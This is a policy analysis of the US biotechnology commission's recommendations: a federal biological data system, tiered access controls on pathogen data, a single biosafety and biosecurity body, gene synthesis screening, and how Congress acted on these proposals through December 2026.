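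The Department of Energy would choose one of its national laboratories to run the Web of Biological Data (WOBD), a single point of entry to data held in many places. After two years of tests, the laboratory would begin connecting it to all existing biological data from federally funded sources. The WOBD would also store new data, supply tools for analysis and control access to the data. Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed* puts federal funding for the core operations of the American Protein Data Bank center at $34.3 million for 2019 to 2023. The WOBD would cost about 20 times as much over the same length of time, but it would cover nearly every kind of biological data, while the Protein Data Bank specializes in one.

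A working prototype, WOBD, already exists and takes its name from the commission's proposal. It draws on descriptions of datasets from dozens of repositories and leaves the data at the source. A user can type a question in plain English to an AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT, which turns it into a database query. According to WOBD, a National Science Foundation award funds the prototype, which is much smaller than the system the commission wanted the Energy Department to build. Its index is strongest on infectious and immune-related diseases, according to OKN's *NIAID Data Ecosystem KG*. The prototype mainly makes data easier to find, so whoever holds a dataset still decides who can have it. But if an AI agent can find and combine datasets, the difficulty of handling biological data will protect the data less than it used to.

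The commission asked the government for a research program rather than one large model. The program would have at least $5 billion and aim to make biology "predictably engineerable". An electrical engineer can be fairly sure how a new circuit will behave, and the commission wanted the same for someone who redesigns a cell. It divided this goal into four problems: working out how genes produce traits, making more precise editing tools, building a "digital twin" of a cell (a computer model that behaves like a real one), and finding early signs that a process will work at factory scale.

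Several of the smaller projects under these involve AI directly. The commission wanted better AI tools for designing proteins and viral vectors, the viruses doctors use to carry genes into a patient's cells. It also wanted language models trained on DNA and protein sequences, and automated instruments to collect training data faster. It called for the "safe integration" of AI tools into research but didn't explain what that would involve. Some of the money would reward teams for reaching set goals, such as building a computer model of an entire cell. The commission deliberately left open which agencies would fund which parts.

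The first of the four problems has the clearest potential for misuse. A model that could predict traits from genes would help breed wheat that survives drought. With the right training data, it could also predict how changing a virus would affect the illness it causes. The National Academies had identified the lack of such data as a barrier, which a successful program would weaken unless someone restricted access to the relevant data.

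### What the commission counted as sensitive

The commission wanted the WOBD's safeguards to be proportionate to the sensitivity of the data, with many decisions made case by case. It offered three contrasts as a starting point:

- **Molecular or functional.** Molecular data describes what a biological system is, such as its DNA sequence. Functional data describes what the system does, such as which enzymes it makes. The commission thought the two raised fairly similar security concerns but wanted "special consideration" for functional data that gives key insights into biology.
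- **Human or non-human.** Most non-human data is already in open databases. The commission wanted restrictions for human data, and noted that some non-human data, such as farm yields, might be a trade secret.
- **Health or non-health.** Human health data has its own privacy laws. Other human data, such as a person's location, could be more open unless someone could use it to identify individuals.

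These contrasts deal mainly with privacy and commercial secrecy. The comment on functional data comes closest to the problem of misuse, but the commission did not mention weapons or pathogens there. A few pages earlier, it had included viruses in its description of biological data, so it knew that the system would hold viral data. It also said that the list was not exhaustive, so the managers of the WOBD could add a category for pathogens, though the recommendation does not require them to.

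The commission was much more specific about China. It wrote that China collects open data from abroad while closing off its own, and that Chinese military researchers could use American data to improve human performance or fight wars. In Recommendation 4.2a, it asks lawmakers to block Chinese access to large, sensitive collections of American biological data. But the commission defines sensitive data as data that could identify a person or a group of people, which includes human genomes but normally not measurements on a virus.

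The existing rules that the commission wanted Congress to oversee also focus on personal data. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) restricts transfers of large amounts of personal data to China and other "countries of concern", even when the holder has removed people's names. The University of Pittsburgh's *DOJ Regulations Regarding Bulk U.S. Sensitive Data* gives April 8, 2025 as the date the rule took effect, which was also the day the commission released its final report. For human genomic data, the threshold is 100 people, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *U.S. Department of Justice Data Security Program*. But the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sensitive personal data* excludes data that does not relate to an individual, so the rule would not stop a Chinese military laboratory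 from downloading an open American dataset on viruses.

Later steps have mostly continued in this direction. A December 2025 notice on controlled access from the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2025) again concerns data from human participants. Enforcement is uneven even for human data. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NIH does not proactively audit specific requirements such as encryption, so it may miss violations that researchers do not report.

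The commission recognized that harmless data can become sensitive. It gave the example of genetic data from gut microbes, which looked innocuous until researchers found that it could identify the person the microbes came from. It therefore told Congress to keep reviewing which types of data need protection. The same reasoning applies to a dataset that becomes dangerous once an AI model can learn from it, but the commission's example was about identifying people.

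### One dataset under two sets of rules

Suppose a federally funded university laboratory studies a family of viruses that infect people. It measures how small genetic differences affect one of the viruses' functions and records each result with the matching sequence. The work might help someone design a vaccine, or help train a model that predicts which changes would make a virus more dangerous.

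Under the commission's plan, the laboratory would first check whether the dataset was large enough for NIST's rules to apply. If so, it would put the data into the standard format and make it accessible within a year. The WOBD's managers would then decide on security. The dataset is functional, which calls for special consideration, but it is also non-human, and most non-human data is open. The distinction between health and non-health data would not apply, because no patient is involved, and the dataset would not count as sensitive under recommendation 4.2a. A cautious manager could restrict it, but leaving it open would be easiest, and model developers could then combine it with other data.

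A different approach came out of a 2025 conference on the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where scientists had agreed on early safety rules for genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers endorsed protecting a narrow band of biological data much as hospitals protect health records, Axios reported in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) presented the proposal in the journal *Science*. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out the details, which were first presented in 2025. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much the data would probably help an AI model gain dangerous abilities.

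| Level | Data covered, in simplified form | Condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of use |
| 2 | Certain functional data on virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity and credentials |
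| 3 | Functional data on virus families likely to infect people, including how they spread or cause disease | Approval of the particular use |
| 4 | Data on variants with dangerous traits beyond those of known natural strains, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

The example dataset would probably belong at level 3, or at level 4 if it covered variants more dangerous than natural ones. The head of the laboratory would propose a level before collecting any data, and a specialist committee would review the choice by a guaranteed deadline. Other scientists could then use the dataset in a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system where they would run their own code. They could take out results that had passed a check, but not the data or any raw model they had trained on highly hazardous data.

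An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, and scientists could appeal its decisions. The rules would apply to companies as well as laboratories with federal grants. Bloomfield and colleagues suggested that Congress pay for the secure computers, since small laboratories could not afford their own. Existing health research systems of this type work for ordinary analysis, but nobody has yet shown that the method works for training very large models.

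The commission could have included something similar, since the four biosecurity organizations had already asked for controlled access to such data. Several people from one of them, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, later helped write the five-level proposal.

### The case for openness and the reply

AlphaFold supports the case for open data because it was trained on the Protein Data Bank, which anyone can use free of charge. Open data on pathogens also has medical value. The University of Leeds described an addition to AlphaFold's database that prioritizes proteins from bacteria on the World Health Organization's list of priority pathogens. The five-level proposal restricts only viral data, so it would not affect that work, but vaccine researchers similarly need viral data.

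Fast access to data is most valuable in an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, considers how the five levels would have worked early in the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak. That would help, but it would come late for models that needed to be trained beforehand. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group led by former officials, argues that datasets and experts must be in place before a crisis. It also calls for secure access, which is compatible with a trusted research environment as long as approval comes quickly. NIH committees can take months to rule on requests for human genetic data, and Bloomfield and colleagues cited those delays as a reason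 for fixed deadlines.

The National Academies raised the more technical objection that nobody can identify in advance exactly which data points would let a model predict greater virulence, and remove them while keeping those that would help it confirm that a vaccine is harmless. A developer would therefore have to exclude large amounts of data, and the best models tend to be trained on everything available. This is a strong argument against deleting data from training, but a weaker one against controlling access, because approved scientists could still train a model on the full dataset inside a secure system. Access controls would mainly burden people who could not get approval and those who wanted to release the resulting model openly.

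Experiments with two existing models suggest that restricting viral data would have some effect. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, and Evo 2, a DNA model, left out certain viral data, and both models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Some of the researchers behind the five-level proposal then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people. It got better at predicting sequences it had not seen and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. This also shows the limits of relying on a careful developer, since anyone who has the model and the missing data can train the model on that data.

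However, these experiments mostly tested sequence data, while the strictest levels cover functional data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledged that some models predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If future models can predict function that way, level 1 will be too lenient and the whole scheme will need revision. The training organization BlueDot Impact argues in *Build biological data access controls* that controls could gain meaningful time, but that nobody is doing the research to confirm it. The claim about research is a little too harsh given the work on Evo 2, though nobody has measured how much time the controls would gain.

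Data controls would also need support from other measures. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar tiers for the tools, with checks on who uses them. This would help with models already trained on sensitive data. Rules in one country would do little if laboratories elsewhere published the same data, so Bloomfield and colleagues consider international agreement essential in the long run.

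The United States can collect biological data on a large scale and still tightly control a small part of it. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on AI-enabled biological weapons, told Axios that the country should build "biodata factories" to help cure diseases and should limit the data most useful for misuse to legitimate scientists (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). The WOBD would suit this approach well. It would already have access controls and standard descriptions for each dataset, so adding a hazard level would be a small technical change.

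If the rules on pathogens came later than the rules on formats, though, some of the most sensitive viral data could already be public. Under the commission's plan, federally funded laboratories would have a year to make their data accessible. The five-level proposal covers only newly created data, presumably because nobody can recall a dataset that others have copied.

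## The proposal for a single federal biosafety and biosecurity body

The commission's final report addresses accidents and misuse mainly in Section 4.4, "Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology". The commission argued that the federal government relies on outdated tools and divides biosafety and biosecurity work among too many agencies. It proposed a new body within the Department of Commerce to take over most of that work, at a cost of $1.04 billion over five years.

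### Pauses, lists and scattered duties

The commission disliked moratoria, calling them "essentially a stop-work order on innovation". Scientists, companies and officials turn to them when research advances faster than the rules. In the early days of genetic engineering, for example, researchers paused some of their own work and then spent years developing safety and ethical oversight with the government. The commission wrote that innovators lose time, money and public trust with every unexpected stop.

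The commission saw a similar pattern in AI. In March 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, many industry leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments because of "profound risks to society and humanity". The government took a year from ChatGPT's release to create the AI Safety Institute, an office within NIST, and lawmakers were still working out how to legislate when the commission reported. The commission thought this slow response lowered confidence in the government's ability to oversee a transformational technology. Biotechnology had not yet had its own "ChatGPT moment", so the government still had time to prepare.

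The leading AI developers did not pause, so the AI case is evidence that government is slow, but not that moratoria do harm. The genetic engineers did, and NIH still uses a revised version of the guidelines that followed, which suggests that a pause can be worthwhile if someone uses the time to write rules. The commission's argument for preparation was better, since a government with experts and procedures already in place would seldom need to stop research. But preparation was the only lesson the commission took from the open letter, and it did not pursue the signatories' fear of what AI itself might do.

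Lists of dangerous organisms have a different weakness. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture control who may hold or study certain pathogens and toxins. The commission accepted that a list works when experts already know how dangerous an organism is, but thought it worked less well for new or poorly understood risks. *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026), a paper from the Federation of American Scientists, adds that researchers may wrongly assume security is not their concern if their organism is not listed.

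David Gillum, a biosafety specialist at the University of Nevada, Reno, gives an example in *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025). A scientist's proposal for routine work on *E. coli*, a common bacterium, passes every checklist. The scientist then removes a gene and puts it back to confirm what it does, and the bacterium unexpectedly grows a shaggy coat of filaments. Such a coat can be associated with a greater ability to cause disease. Because the species is the same as before, checking the proposal against a list would miss the new risk.

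The commission also found that agencies duplicated some work and neglected other work. Laboratory staff answer the same questions for different inspectors on different schedules. Responsibility for the security of gene synthesis was split among the health department, the FBI and the White House. The standards were still voluntary in February 2025, although the industry wanted common, enforceable ones. Many of the agencies saw biosafety and biosecurity as peripheral to their main missions.

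Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority*, counted at least eight programs across four agencies and two departments. Their paper came from the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M, one of the four organizations that had answered the commission's staff in 2024. They also pointed out that neither the FBI nor the CDC can advise a biotechnology firm that notices a customer behaving oddly, but not oddly enough to suggest terrorism.

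The government has also been slow to update its rules. It took 13 years to revise its guidance on gene synthesis screening, and the new version still covered only federal research. It took ten years to modernize oversight of "dual-use research of concern", meaning research that could be misused to cause serious harm. A federal committee recommended changes to the Select Agent Program in 2015, but according to the commission, the necessary changes had still not been made ten years later. These delays matter more now that AI can help design new proteins, because a rule based on known sequences may be out of date long before the government revises it.

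The commission added that the government does not routinely check whether its rules work, so it does not know how much safety they provide or how much innovation they prevent. Evidence on accidents is also limited. Snyder and colleagues cite a 1979 analysis of more than 4,000 laboratory-acquired infections that could not determine the immediate cause in 80% of cases. The lack of evidence is a good reason to pay for safety research, but it also means that nobody can show from data that a single agency would prevent more accidents than the present arrangement.

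### What the new body would do

In recommendation 4.4a, the commission said Congress "must" direct the executive branch to advance safe, secure and responsible biotechnology. It offered the new body as "one solution", so Congress could meet that goal with a different design. But the commission rejected leaving each agency to improve on its own, which the health and homeland security departments had proposed in December 2024.

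It called Commerce "the logical place" for the body because the department has a culture of promoting innovation, experience with measurement and standards through NIST, and a focus on security. The body would have five responsibilities:

1. **Finding risks.** It would test equipment and advanced tools, study reports from laboratories and companies, protect whistleblowers' access to it, and hold regular forums on gaps in oversight.
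2. **Paying for better tools.** It would fund research on safety and security in the style of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, which backs ambitious projects with clear goals. It could also try out new methods with companies in a "sandbox", a controlled trial.
3. **Spreading good practice.** It would standardize best practices across the agencies that fund research and help train specialists.
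4. **Making and enforcing policy.** It would modernize the Select Agent Program and enforce gene synthesis screening at once, license high-containment laboratories, accredit their safety and security staff, and update other policies over time.
5. **Working with other countries.** It would share information and technical advances, and help improve international standards.

The commission illustrated the fourth responsibility with a diagram of the programs it wanted to bring together.

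| Present holder | Examples of work the new body would consolidate |
|---|---|
| CDC and Department of Agriculture | Select Agent Program, laboratory oversight |
| NIH | Laboratory oversight, guidelines on recombinant DNA, advisory boards |
| Health department's preparedness office | Gene synthesis screening guidelines |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Cybersecurity for biology, stress tests of gene synthesis security |
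| Executive Office of the President | 2023 executive order on AI, screening frameworks, policy on dual-use research |
| No agency | No-fault reporting, biosafety and biosecurity training |

Under no-fault reporting, a laboratory could describe an accident or near miss without being punished for reporting it. Airlines and hospitals have such systems, and many safety experts credit them with reducing errors. In 2003, prosecutors charged the physician and scientist Thomas Butler after he failed to account for 30 vials of plague bacteria. Many researchers considered the case grossly unfair, and scientists who remember it may hesitate to report a missing vial. The commission did not specify which conduct could still be punished. Snyder and colleagues were more specific, and would treat most mistakes as chances to learn but immediately penalize recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing.

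The licensing system would cover laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4, the two highest of four levels of containment. Level 4 is for the most dangerous pathogens. Many current safety rules apply only to laboratories that accept federal money. If Congress made the licensing system as comprehensive as the commission wanted, it would also cover private laboratories that accept none.

But a licensing office does not learn about a laboratory that never applies. Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz (2024), in *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States*, cite an illegal company in Reedley, California, that stored human pathogens without proper safeguards until officials found it by chance. Snyder and colleagues proposed monitoring sales of products that have few uses outside pathogen research, such as the suits worn in biosafety level 4 laboratories. The commission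 did not include such monitoring in section 4.4, and without it licensing would mainly affect people who already intended to follow the rules.

### How the body would handle an AI-designed sequence

Suppose a customer uses a biological design tool to design a poisonous protein that resembles no toxin on any list, and orders the DNA for it from a commercial supplier. Screening finds no match, and the supplier ships the order. The Select Agent Program does not cover the protein. If the customer has no federal funding, the NIH guidelines do not apply either.

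The commission's plan would add two more chances to notice the problem. The new body would fund machine learning that estimates how worrying a new sequence is, so the supplier's software might predict that the protein was toxic even though it matched nothing known. If the software missed it, an employee might still notice that the customer had no laboratory address, and could report the order to the body without fear of getting the company into trouble.

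The body's specialists would then assess the sequence. They would bring in the FBI if the customer appeared to intend harm. If the supplier's software had failed, they could pay for a better version, test it with several suppliers in the sandbox, and require the rest of the industry to meet the new standard. They would also share the improvement abroad, since the next customer might order from a foreign supplier.

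This is a clear improvement on a list that officials revise once a decade, because the same body would find the gap, fund the fix and enforce it. The weakest step is the prediction, because the commission listed the software as something to develop, and software that judges a protein by its likely function will sometimes flag harmless research or miss a real poison. The body could also first act only at the supplier, and someone with a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, need not place an order. The commission noted that such machines cost only tens of thousands of dollars. Snyder and colleagues would extend the screening rules to companies that sell them, which the commission left out of recommendation 4.4a.

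The design tool's developer would have no new duties in this case. The commission did not ask for tests of whether the tool could design such proteins or for checks on who was using it.

### The missing tests of AI models

Only one of the 49 recommendations, that NIST make biological data ready for AI models, has AI in its title, and none mentions testing general-purpose models. In section 4.4, the commission treated AI mostly as a reason to modernize biosecurity and a tool for doing so. It listed AI-powered protein design among the advances that older policies had not anticipated, and it wanted the new body to help other agencies with cybersecurity rules for "biological algorithms and data".

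The commission's staff had gone further in White Paper 4, which included ideas for publication guidance and independent risk assessments of individual models. The final report recommends neither, though it does recommend several other ideas from the paper, including cloud labs and an office to compare American technology with that of rivals. The commission may have assumed that the AI Safety Institute would test models, but it did not explain the omissions in section 4.4.

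The proposal comes closest to covering AI where it gives the body a duty to test "equipment and advanced tools" in the laboratory. Officials could read that phrase to include biological design tools. It fits chatbots less well, because the worry with chatbots is the advice they give people. Gene synthesis screening would not detect someone who already has a virus and asks a chatbot why it will not grow, because that person never orders any DNA. If they worked outside a licensed laboratory, the body might never learn of them.

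The diagram's entry for the 2023 executive order on AI does not fill this gap. President Biden's order told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results. A body that inherited this task would have had some influence over AI companies, but the commission named only the order and did not specify which of its many functions should move. President Trump had also revoked the order on January 20, 2025, 11 weeks before the final report came out. According to BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025), the commission completed the report in 2024, which would explain why the order was still in the diagram. Yet the same section describes the gene synthesis rules as of February 2025, so the commission had revised at least part of the section after the revocation.

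In September 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) agreed with the commission that such a body should be "a key element" of protecting the bioeconomy, and wanted it to cover human, animal and plant health. NTI asked that the body coordinate on AI with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. It also asked Congress to give the center at least $8 million a year to develop safety standards for AI in biology and promote best practices.

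NTI's request would come to $40 million over five years, less than 4% of what the commission wanted for the new body, so the commission could easily have included work on AI models. The center already has experience with AI, which is a reason to leave the models to it. But that arrangement makes sense only if someone has a clear duty to act when a test finds a biological danger, and a request to coordinate does not create that duty.

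As further conditions, NTI asked Congress to require agencies to consider biosafety and biosecurity before funding research that someone could misuse, and to reserve at least 1 to 2 percent of federal biotechnology spending for innovation in safety and security. Under the commission's $15 billion plan, that would be $150 million to $300 million. The commission's figure for the new body is more than three times $300 million, but that money would also have to cover licensing and enforcement.

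### One body or several

The practical argument for a single body is that someone would be responsible. FAS argues that when White House officials learn of a new biological risk today, they have no one agency they can tell to solve it. A researcher with a question may likewise have to ask several offices. Snyder and colleagues also point to Switzerland, Canada and Britain, which have more cohesive systems and research productivity that rivals or exceeds that of the United States.

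Foreign examples show that strict, coherent oversight is compatible with good science, but they do not establish how many agencies a country needs. Britain's Health and Safety Executive oversees most pathogen research, while a separate counterterrorism office oversees the rules on pathogens and toxins that terrorists might use. Consistent rules and a clear division of duties may matter more than having a single agency.

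FAS also argued that if a suitable agency had existed, the country would have had gene synthesis screening within 18 months instead of waiting about two decades for basic oversight. The paper offers no evidence for the 18-month figure, and a new agency would still have needed legal powers, money and agreement on what to screen. The paper's contact is Sam Weiss Evans, who led the commission's team on biosecurity and responsible innovation, according to NC State's *Sam Weiss Evans on Transforming American Biosecurity*. The paper is therefore useful as a statement of what the plan's supporters want, but it is not an independent endorsement.

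Moving programs would be difficult. Gillum and colleagues, who favor a single agency, expected legal, logistical and bureaucratic hurdles, and strong political resistance to creating any new federal agency. They also warned that transfers from existing programs would not provide enough money, because much of the new agency's work is not currently assigned to anyone. Inspectors and scientists could spend years reorganizing instead of watching for new risks. The commission's plan would reduce this danger by starting with the Select Agent Program and gene synthesis and taking on other policies later.

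The proposal also risks losing expertise, because CDC and NIH scientists know the pathogens and an office in Commerce would have to hire or borrow people like them. Snyder and colleagues would therefore let the CDC and NIH continue to write their own laboratory safety guidelines, while the new agency coordinated updates with its regulations. The commission could adopt this compromise without changing its basic plan.

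A single agency can apply different rules to different laboratories, which could address some biosafety professionals' worries about uniform rules. *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences*, which discusses a 2025 executive order on research oversight, warns that a one-size-fits-all approach will not work because laboratories differ widely in resources, purpose and tolerance for risk. A university that grows harmless yeast, for example, should not need the same inspections as a laboratory that studies Ebola. Gillum and colleagues proposed binding regulation for the most dangerous work, with guidance and voluntary compliance for the rest.

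Political interference is harder to prevent through institutional design. Franz (2026), in *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, a reply to Gillum, supported better oversight but argued that partisanship could undermine any new framework before it became established. Rules that change with every administration leave no time to build expertise. A single body would be more vulnerable to partisanship than eight separate programs, since one hostile appointment could affect all of its work. Snyder and colleagues wanted a director whom the President could remove only for cause. The commission proposed no such protection in section 4.4, and a body inside Commerce would normally answer to the secretary, whom the President can remove at will.

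### Enforcement in a department that promotes industry

The commission cited the papers by Snyder and colleagues and by Gillum and colleagues to support its proposal for a new entity, but both groups wanted a more independent agency than the commission proposed. Snyder and colleagues wrote that it must be separate from any department that "funds, conducts, or promotes life sciences research", and they wanted it to report directly to the President. Gillum and colleagues wanted it to have no association with an agency that funds such research. They also applied a test from Congress's audit agency that an overseer should be structurally distinct from those it oversees.

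The concern about housing a biosafety regulator in a department that also promotes biotechnology has a precedent in nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety until Congress split the two jobs in the 1970s, after years of complaints that promotion came first. A biosafety regulator could face the same pressure. If it learned that a popular screening product missed dangerous sequences, ordering an immediate fix might delay shipments across an industry that the rest of the department was trying to help grow.

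Commerce has advantages over the health department, the most obvious alternative. The health department funds much pathogen research through the NIH and runs its own high-containment laboratories, so if it kept enforcement, it would continue to judge its own work. Commerce has less at stake in that research. It also has experience restricting the companies it promotes, because its Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would likewise have the Secretary of Commerce write gene synthesis rules.

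The commission's other recommendations weaken this defense. They would give Commerce $1.065 billion for an Independence Investment Fund to back technology startups, slightly more than the department would receive for the safety body. They would also have Commerce help build factories for testing production at larger scale and create a center for making medicines. If the fund bought a stake in a DNA synthesis company, one part of Commerce would gain from the company's growth while another decided whether to penalize it. The commission wanted a manager from outside government to run the fund, which would reduce the conflict, but the department would still have an interest in the fund's success.

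The same problem exists on a smaller scale inside the body, which would help laboratories, fund their research and enforce rules against them. Combining these roles has benefits, since inspectors who see the same failure repeatedly can tell researchers what needs fixing. But a laboratory may not ask for advice if it could lose its license as a result. Snyder and colleagues would put technical assistance in an office separate from the regulators and legally protect anyone who followed its advice. Congress could require the same of a body in Commerce.

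Not all supporters of the body have adopted the commission's proposal to place it in the Commerce Department. NTI asked for an "agile and independent" agency and did not mention Commerce as its location. FAS left the location to political negotiation and listed what any design must be able to do, such as oversee privately funded research, create new kinds of rules and test them before full use. An independent agency would be better because it would not have to choose between safety and its own department's investments, but it would be harder to get through Congress. If lawmakers choose Commerce, they could still give the body its own budget and a director with a fixed term, and legally bar the secretary from interfering in individual cases.

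## What Congress and the White House did with the proposals

In its August 2026 newsletter, sixteen months after publishing its final report, NSCEB counted 26 provisions in law that reflected its recommendations. It also listed 32 bipartisan bills, nine recommendations that the White House had included in executive actions, and 40 that had seen "legislative action" in at least one chamber. This is a strong record for an advisory body, but the commission counts even provisions that only partly reflect a recommendation, and a recommendation can be among the 40 without becoming law. Most of the success came early. According to NSCEB's *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026), 21 provisions were already law on January 1, 2026, and executive actions already included nine recommendations.

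The totals do not show which measures the commission caused. For example, an April 2025 research note for the U.S. Congress matched the commission's advice on coordinating federal biotechnology work with a bill on joint research by the Energy and Agriculture departments. The House had passed that bill two weeks before the commission published its report. The commission deserves more credit where its own members introduced a measure, or where an idea is so unusual that it probably came from the commission.

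The table shows where the main proposals stood on December 8, 2026. Congress usually authorizes a program in one law and funds it in another, so a program can exist in law but have no funding.

| Proposal | Status | Money | Main origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House coordination office | Pending (S. 1387, H.R. 2756) | None; the bill would authorize about $132 million over five years | The commission |
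| Limits on certain Chinese suppliers | Enacted December 2025 | Not applicable, since this is a restriction | A bill from the previous Congress |
| Web of Biological Data | Pending (S. 4770, H.R. 9307) | None for the full system | The commission |
| NIST standards for AI-ready data | Pending (S. 4069, H.R. 7907) | None under the bill | The commission |
| Cloud laboratories | Under way at the National Science Foundation; a Pentagon pilot is pending | $400 million announced | The commission and others |
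| Single biosafety and biosecurity body | Stalled | None | The commission and earlier academic proposals |
| Gene synthesis screening | Executive policy issued November 2026; law pending (S. 3741, H.R. 10197) | NIST's part depends on available funds | Industry practice and a 2024 federal framework |

### The coordination office

The commission's first recommendation was a National Biotechnology Coordination Office at the White House. The commission's four members in Congress introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act on April 9, 2025, the day after the report came out, according to Mondaq's *National Biotechnology Initiative Act Would Implement Recommendations from NSCEB’s Final Report*. The bill would give the President 180 days to start a government-wide initiative, according to NSCEB's summary, *The National Biotechnology Initiative Act* (2025). The new office would coordinate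 research, regulation, workforce training and national security work across agencies.

The commission clearly led to the *National Biotechnology Initiative Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), but the bill has not advanced far. It went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which held a hearing on March 19, 2026, the last action that BillTrack50 records. Representative Stephanie Bice, a commissioner, then submitted the bill as an amendment to the House defense bill for fiscal year 2027. *Why a US senator wants a biotech leader in the White House* (Maddox, 2026) reported that Senator Todd Young, the commission's chair, was still asking in September 2026 for a biotechnology leader who "has the president's ear".

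The House Appropriations Committee has offered a partial substitute. In a report attached to one of its 2027 spending bills, it recognized the importance of central coordination and told the White House budget office to report on biotechnology spending across agencies and on overlaps and gaps in regulation. Agencies usually follow such instructions but are not legally bound by them, so NSCEB overstated their force when it wrote that such language gains "the weight of law" once a bill leaves committee. A budget report also could not settle disputes between agencies, as an office with staff could.

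### The defense act for 2026

The commission had the most success with the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. Congress directed the Pentagon to create a Biotechnology Management Office. Goodwin's *Final FY 2026 NDAA Includes BIOSECURE* (2025) traces this and the act's other biotechnology provisions for the Pentagon to the commission's report. The other provisions include new funding authority for biomanufacturing and programs to strengthen supply chains and bring products to market, according to Goodwin's *BIOSECURE Act Included in Final Draft NDAA Compromise Text* (2025).

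Commissioners were well placed to get these provisions adopted. Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills* (2025) reported that one of them, Representative Ro Khanna, was the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that added four of the biotechnology provisions. Khanna acknowledged that much of the remaining work belonged to other committees. Congress passes a defense act every year, and the leaders of the armed services committees had chosen most of the commissioners. Proposals for the Pentagon could therefore go into a bill that passes reliably, with sponsors who knew them well, while proposals for the Energy Department or NIST needed the support of committees that had no part in creating the commission.

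The provisions' likely impact is less clear. BioCentury's *Defense bill’s China, biotech research provisions likely to have limited impact* (2025) predicted that they would have modest effects on reliance on Chinese firms and the sale of products from Pentagon-funded research.

The same act contains the BIOSECURE Act, which limits federal business with certain Chinese biotechnology suppliers. According to Arnold & Porter's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law in the United States* (2025), a federal agency may not sign or renew a contract with a company that uses equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern" to carry it out. For example, a laboratory that sequences DNA for the Defense Department could not use a listed company's machine for that work. The restrictions also apply to federal grants and loans.

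A company can be listed because it appears on the Pentagon's existing list of Chinese military companies or because the White House budget office designates it after a review with other agencies. The budget office must publish its first list within a year of enactment, that is, by December 18, 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIOSECURE Act Included in Final Draft NDAA Compromise Text*. Existing arrangements with listed companies have five years to wind down.

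The commission had called for limits of this kind, but members of Congress had already introduced the BIOSECURE Act in the 2023–2024 session. Morrison Foerster's *BIOSECURE Act Update* (2025) attributes the bill's failure that session partly to worries about due process for the companies it targeted. Earlier versions named five Chinese firms. Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) describes how the final version replaced the names with criteria. This change partly addressed the due process objection. The commission's support probably helped the bill, which had nearly passed without it.

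Supplier limits protect the country against dependence on China and the loss of data, but they do little about an accident in an American laboratory or a person who uses an AI model to plan an attack. Members of Congress continue to propose more supplier limits. *House Bills Targeting Chinese Technology in U.S. Defense Systems Would Address Biotechnology* (Bergeson, 2026) describes three bills on Chinese dual-use technology that Representative Sheri Biggs introduced in October 2026.

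### The defense act for 2027

The defense bill for fiscal year 2027 was not yet law on December 8, 2026. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House Armed Services Committee released the final text on the evening of December 8 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*).

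The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes prizes for biotechnology research, a pilot program for biomanufacturing equipment that forces can take into the field, and another for cloud laboratories. In the House committee's earlier version, at least one of the cloud laboratories had to focus on biotechnology. According to NSCEB's *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026), that version also included a trial of wastewater monitoring at military bases, along with a system meant to detect pathogens without knowing in advance which one to look for. Such monitoring would help with both natural and engineered outbreaks.

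The Senate committee's version went further on AI. NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026) lists section 1654, which would require the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for evaluating and reducing the biosecurity risks of AI models. The section would also bar the Pentagon from buying models inconsistent with the framework. Section 882 would stop certain organizations that work with the Pentagon from giving sensitive synthetic biology information to foreign entities of concern.

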